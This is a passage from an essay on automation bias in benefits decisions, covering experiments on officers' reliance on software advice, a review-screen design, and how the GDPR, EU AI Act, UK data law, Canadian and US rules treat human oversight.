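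The main reason to expect planted errors to help is that people miss rare things more often than common ones, as Wolfe and colleagues found. The common tools in their experiment appeared in half the images, whereas planted errors would make up only about 5 per cent of an officer's queue, so the benefit could be much smaller than in the experiment. Officers who come to expect errors may also override more correct recommendations. The system also has to stop planted decisions before they reach claimants.

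Holding people accountable can also help, depending on what they are accountable for. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Paying people more for correct answers can have a similar effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and people accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues may have failed because only the best tenth of participants could win it.

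Accountability for visible mistakes can have the opposite effect, as it seems to have had on judges facing re-election. An agency that wants officers to be accurate would have to recheck some of the recommendations they accept as well as their overrides. Rechecking five of every 100 files, at 15 minutes each, would take a supervisor 75 minutes.

The evidence on training is mixed. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, a lesson about automation errors reduced only commission errors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes similar training without AI. Mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors made more accurate diagnoses in written cases, but a course in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. Training may also have helped the West Point cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues, but only 236 of the 529 invited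 cadets completed the survey, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

### Software that checks the officer

An agency could also reverse the roles, with the officer drafting a decision and the software checking it for mistakes. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that deferring to a system interferes with a person's duty to exercise judgment, which is an ethical reason to design for more independent thought. They propose "reflection machines" that would add friction and encourage more critical trust.

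In the earlier example, the agency's officers, working alone, correctly decide 820 of the 900 claims on which the software would be right and 60 of the 100 on which it would be wrong. If each claim has only two possible outcomes, the software will disagree with the officers' drafts on 140 claims. The officer is wrong on 80 of these and right on 60.

If the officers look at those 140 again and settle three-quarters of each type correctly, they get 925 decisions right, slightly more than the 920 when the software advised them first. On the 100 claims that the software gets wrong, they are right 45 times instead of 30. Forty errors remain hidden because the officer and the software made the same mistake.

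The three-quarters figure is an assumption, and experience in Douglas County suggests officers might defend their drafts instead. Reversing the roles also saves no time, because officers make all 1,000 decisions themselves and then reconsider 140 of them. This design suits an agency that wants better decisions more than one that has to clear a backlog.

### A review screen for the cleaner's claim

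An agency could combine several of these ideas and reserve the most time-consuming ones for claims where errors are most likely. Suppose its officers take 12 minutes per claim, and 20 of every 100 claims involve irregular earnings. The screen shows the recommendation immediately for the other 80. The times in the table are rough assumptions.

| What the screen does | Evidence for it | Extra time per 100 claims |
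|---|---|---|
| Has the officer enter the lease's end date on every claim | Experts who had suggestions overlooked medical terms the model had not suggested | 100 minutes |
| For irregular earnings, lists each payment separately and hides the recommendation | Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations help when they make checking easier | 40 minutes |
| Has the officer mark which payments count and choose an award | Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helps when the AI is wrong | 20 minutes |
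| Reveals the software's award and highlights any payment that accounts for a difference | Nobody accepted a wrong maze answer when the line changed colour | 20 minutes |
| Drafts a letter for each possible award | Beck and colleagues found that people corrected fewer figures when correcting took more effort | None |
| Adds five planted errors | People miss rare targets more often | 85 minutes |

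The officer handling the cleaner's claim sees £600 labelled "back pay", excludes it and calculates a regular income of £900 a month. The screen then shows the software's figure of £1,100 and highlights the £600. The officer can see why the two figures differ and send the letter for a full award with one click. If officers keep excluding back pay, the agency should correct the software, but the screen would still help with the next kind of payment that nobody had planned for.

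The extra steps add 265 minutes per 100 claims, so an officer who used to close 35 claims in a seven-hour day would close about 29. Unless the agency lowered its targets, officers would rush through the new steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

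There is little evidence from officials for most of these steps. The experiments on forcing, mazes and selective advice used online workers. Among officials, the Dutch police and Douglas County caseworkers changed little in response to explanations or late advice. An agency would do well to try the screen on a random sample of claims before requiring it everywhere.

If budgets are tight, the steps for irregular earnings should come first. Suppose the software is wrong on two of the 20 irregular claims, and those steps raise the share of errors that officers catch from half to three-quarters. For every 200 claims, officers would then spend 160 more minutes and catch one more wrong recommendation. Using all the steps would take almost nine hours for the same improvement, although officers would also find some expired leases.

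## What does the law ask of the officer who signs the decision?

Many laws treat a decision differently once a person takes part in it. If software alone reduces the hotel cleaner's award, the agency may have to tell the cleaner so and offer a review by a human. If an officer signs the same reduction, those duties may disappear. An agency therefore has a legal reason to add an officer, whether or not the officer catches any errors. Yet the dangers can be much the same with or without the officer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) warned that officials might follow a computer's advice blindly or to reduce their own responsibility.

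### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, its data protection law. The article, as quoted in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the last exception.

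In this case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but cited trade secrecy when she asked how it had weighed the factors behind it. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

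The EU's Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that lenders refused applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court of Justice took this finding from the German court's description of lenders' behaviour.

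The judgment's reasoning could also apply to public agencies. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories the computer assigned. Poland abolished that system before the judgment, but an agency with a similar record today would struggle to argue that its clerks made the decisions. Its best argument would be that it holds both the score and the file, so it can explain the result, which the lender could not do.

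However, the ruling is a crude test of human review, because it depends on how closely decisions follow the score, and both good and bad review can produce a high acceptance rate.

### The AI Act names automation bias

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and some used in asylum, policing and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires suppliers to provide such systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to:

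- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

All five concern what the overseer can do. A supplier could meet them without showing that officers catch any particular share of wrong recommendations. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since the lesson that Skitka and colleagues tested did not reduce omission errors. An officer who had been taught the same lesson might question the cleaner's reduced award and still overlook an expired lease.

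A separate article requires agencies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The general duty to train staff is now weaker. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any specific level of it.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, pairs did no better than individuals, but those pairs worked side by side, and separate checks might work better.

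The training duty has applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, including those on oversight, do not yet apply to agencies. They were due to cover benefits software from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that introduced a benefits tool in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost four years before Article 14 applied.

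The Act also exempts some tools that only prepare an assessment, provided they do not profile people. A supplier might claim this exemption for software that summarises asylum interviews, even though the summary affects which facts the officer notices.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision is significant and uses personal data, Article 22C requires the agency to:

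- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations
- provide human intervention on request
- let the person contest the decision.

Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Software may not make a significant decision alone using such data unless the person explicitly consents, or unless there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract.

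Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the four safeguards do not apply if an officer is meaningfully involved, even when AI has materially influenced the result. The cleaner could still appeal against the reduced award under benefits law, but Article 22C would not oblige the agency to mention the software.

Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful", which the Act does not define. Agencies must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and with Parliament's approval ministers can make regulations that classify particular arrangements as meaningful or not. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, advises that human review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. According to Chambers' *What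 does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be actively and genuinely involved, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" them. An officer who clicks "approve" without reading would meet that standard, though outside the intelligence services the same click should not count as meaningful involvement.

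This creates a problem for the sensible officer in the earlier example, who checked the 20 claims with irregular earnings and signed the other 80 unread. Nobody was meaningfully involved in those 80 decisions, so the agency probably owed those claimants the safeguards in Article 22C, even though its records would show an officer's signature on all 100 claims.

The agency could solve this by offering the safeguards to everyone. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO's draft takes a similar approach to a related problem, recommending that organisations apply the safeguards to everyone when they cannot reliably tell which people a decision affects significantly. The article also reports that the draft excludes systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as declining a type of payment card. If the ICO read that exclusion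 broadly, it might cover software that averages earnings by a fixed formula, the calculation that made the cleaner's award wrong.

### Must the officer understand the advice?

Other laws apply alongside data protection law. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) also assesses the Home Office's tools under human rights law, equality law and public law, the rules courts use to review official decisions. One of those rules may require an agency to investigate the software before relying on a recommendation.

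The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in 1976. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the new school year. The education secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the previous plan for comprehensive schools. According to Huq, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He had not, because he had never found out whether the council could select pupils adequately without the teachers.

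Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is needed would depend on the law in question and how heavily the agency relies on the tool. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making* similarly advises that a council may struggle to show it decided properly if it cannot explain the source or quality of its key inputs.

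For the cleaner's claim, this would mean that someone at the agency has to know how often the software miscalculates irregular earnings. Each officer can't realistically be expected to investigate that, but the agency could test the software once, tell officers that it gets, for example, one in ten of these claims wrong, and require them to check the individual payments.

Courts apply the duty leniently, though. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the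 more an agency relies on a recommendation, the more irrational it is for the agency not to know whether the software works.

Even on Huq's view, mainly agencies that never tested their software would breach the duty. An agency that tested it thoroughly but then gave officers too little time to read the file would have made the inquiries the duty requires. A claimant would need another legal argument or an ordinary appeal on the facts.

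### Rules that apply with or without an officer

Canada and the United States have tried to remove the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound most federal departments since 2019, covers technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it. Before using a system, a department must assess its impact, publish the assessment and assign the system to one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

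A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign. But for the decisions with the greatest impact, the directive still relies on that officer to notice mistakes. Bellissimo's complaint about the immigration department suggests that a broad definition does not stop departments from describing their tools as only support.

The US memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and public benefits. A system can qualify whether or not a human oversees it. Agencies must test it in advance, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements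 in some cases.

"Principal basis" is similar to the European court's "draws strongly", and an agency could still argue that its software is only one factor among several. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it does not directly govern how Nevada's state employment department uses its software.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies on human oversight found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green argued that all three assume people can reliably judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, though the evidence on reliance gives little reason to expect this.

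His second objection is that these policies make flawed tools easier to adopt. A city that would hesitate to let an unreliable risk score decide who stays in jail may accept the score once officials promise that a judge will have the final say. If the judge then follows a bad score, the judge becomes the "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for the tool's error.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to support any proposed human oversight with evidence that the oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with their approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a move from human oversight to institutional oversight.

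The requirement for evidence is the more convincing half of the proposal. Under Robodebt, it would have forced the Australian government to explain why averaging a year's income could prove a debt before it sent demands to hundreds of thousands of people. Democratic approval is a less certain protection, because politicians may approve a system for its harshness, and ministers backed Robodebt as a savings measure.

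Delay also harms claimants if the tool works. In the earlier example, officers made 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 claims with the software. If a review took a year and the agency decided 12,000 claims in that time, 480 more people would receive a wrong decision than if officers had used the software. An agency could reduce this harm by testing the tool on a random sample of claims during the review. Under Green's approach, software must also meet a stricter standard than unaided officers, who never have to prove their accuracy before they start work.

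### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

Defenders of human decisions can accept much of Green's evidence and still want an officer involved. One reason is contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that oversight researchers concentrate on the professional who uses the system, when they should also ask whether the affected person can understand and question the decision. The cleaner needs to reach someone who will listen to an explanation about back pay and can change the award.

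That person need not be the officer who signed the first decision. A good appeals process could provide one even if software decided alone, so contestability is a better argument for accessible appeals than for requiring an officer to sign every decision. But appeals help only people who use them, and few of the Dutch benefit applicants appealed. An officer who calls applicants before reducing their awards also helps those who would never have complained.

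Dignity is another reason. Someone who loses their home may want a human being to have considered their situation, even if software would have reached the same result. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. Unlike software, a judge can imagine being in the dock. The argument concerns what people owe one another, so accuracy figures cannot refute it. However, it supports only decisions that a person has actually considered. Some claimants may also prefer software, as the Dutch student whose official disapproved of the car might have.

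A third argument concerns answerability, the expectation that someone can give the reasons for a decision and defend them. Huq notes that legal responsibility stays with the public authority when AI assists an official, so the agency's liability doesn't depend on the officer's signature. The officer can contribute by knowing why the decision went the way it did. Language models make this knowledge harder to verify, because they can write a plausible letter of reasons for a decision that nobody thought through. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) considers whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. It also describes law professor Adam Samaha's view that rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified, for instance as a way to get decent decisions without using too many resources when officials have too much work.

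The last argument does concern accuracy, but only in unusual cases. Reuben Binns, who studies data protection and algorithms, defends human judgment as a way to achieve individual justice, which means judging people on their own circumstances rather than on what is usually true of people like them. The worker who quit to nurse a dying parent needs an officer who can recognise a good reason that the rules don't cover. Software that is right 99 per cent of the time could still be wrong in nearly every case like this one.

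This argument supports sending unusual cases to officers with time to consider them. A law that requires the same human review for every file could make this harder by spreading officers' attention over thousands of routine claims. But software may not recognise an unusual case, so the agency would need other ways for these cases to reach an officer, such as a box on the form where claimants can say their situation is unusual.

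### What proof could the law demand?

None of these rules sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that officers must catch. Most could require better evidence without a new theory of oversight.

| Rule | Evidence it could require |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An audit of overrides and accepted recommendations, showing that officers weigh evidence beyond the score |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A trial in which officers review known errors, first by the supplier and then at the agency's normal caseload |
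| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | Regulations that require access to the original documents, time to read them and a passed test with planted errors |
| Tameside duty | Error rates for each type of claim, with records showing that officers received them |
| Canada's directive | Results of a trial with officers in the published impact assessment |
| US memorandum | Advance tests that compare officers using the tool with officers working alone |

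A test with planted errors need not be expensive. Suppose a regulator required officers to catch at least 70 per cent of wrong recommendations. If an agency planted 100 errors and its officers caught 80, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 71 to 87 per cent, so the agency would narrowly pass. If it planted only 20 and they caught 16, the interval would run from 58 to 92 per cent, which is too wide to show whether they met the requirement.

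At 12 minutes per claim, reviewing 100 planted errors would take 20 hours, spread across the whole office. The test also needs 100 recommendations known to be right, which would bring the total to 40 hours. The agency would have to run the test during ordinary work, with the usual targets and interruptions. A regulator would learn little about a busy office from a trial without a backlog, like the one in Colorado.
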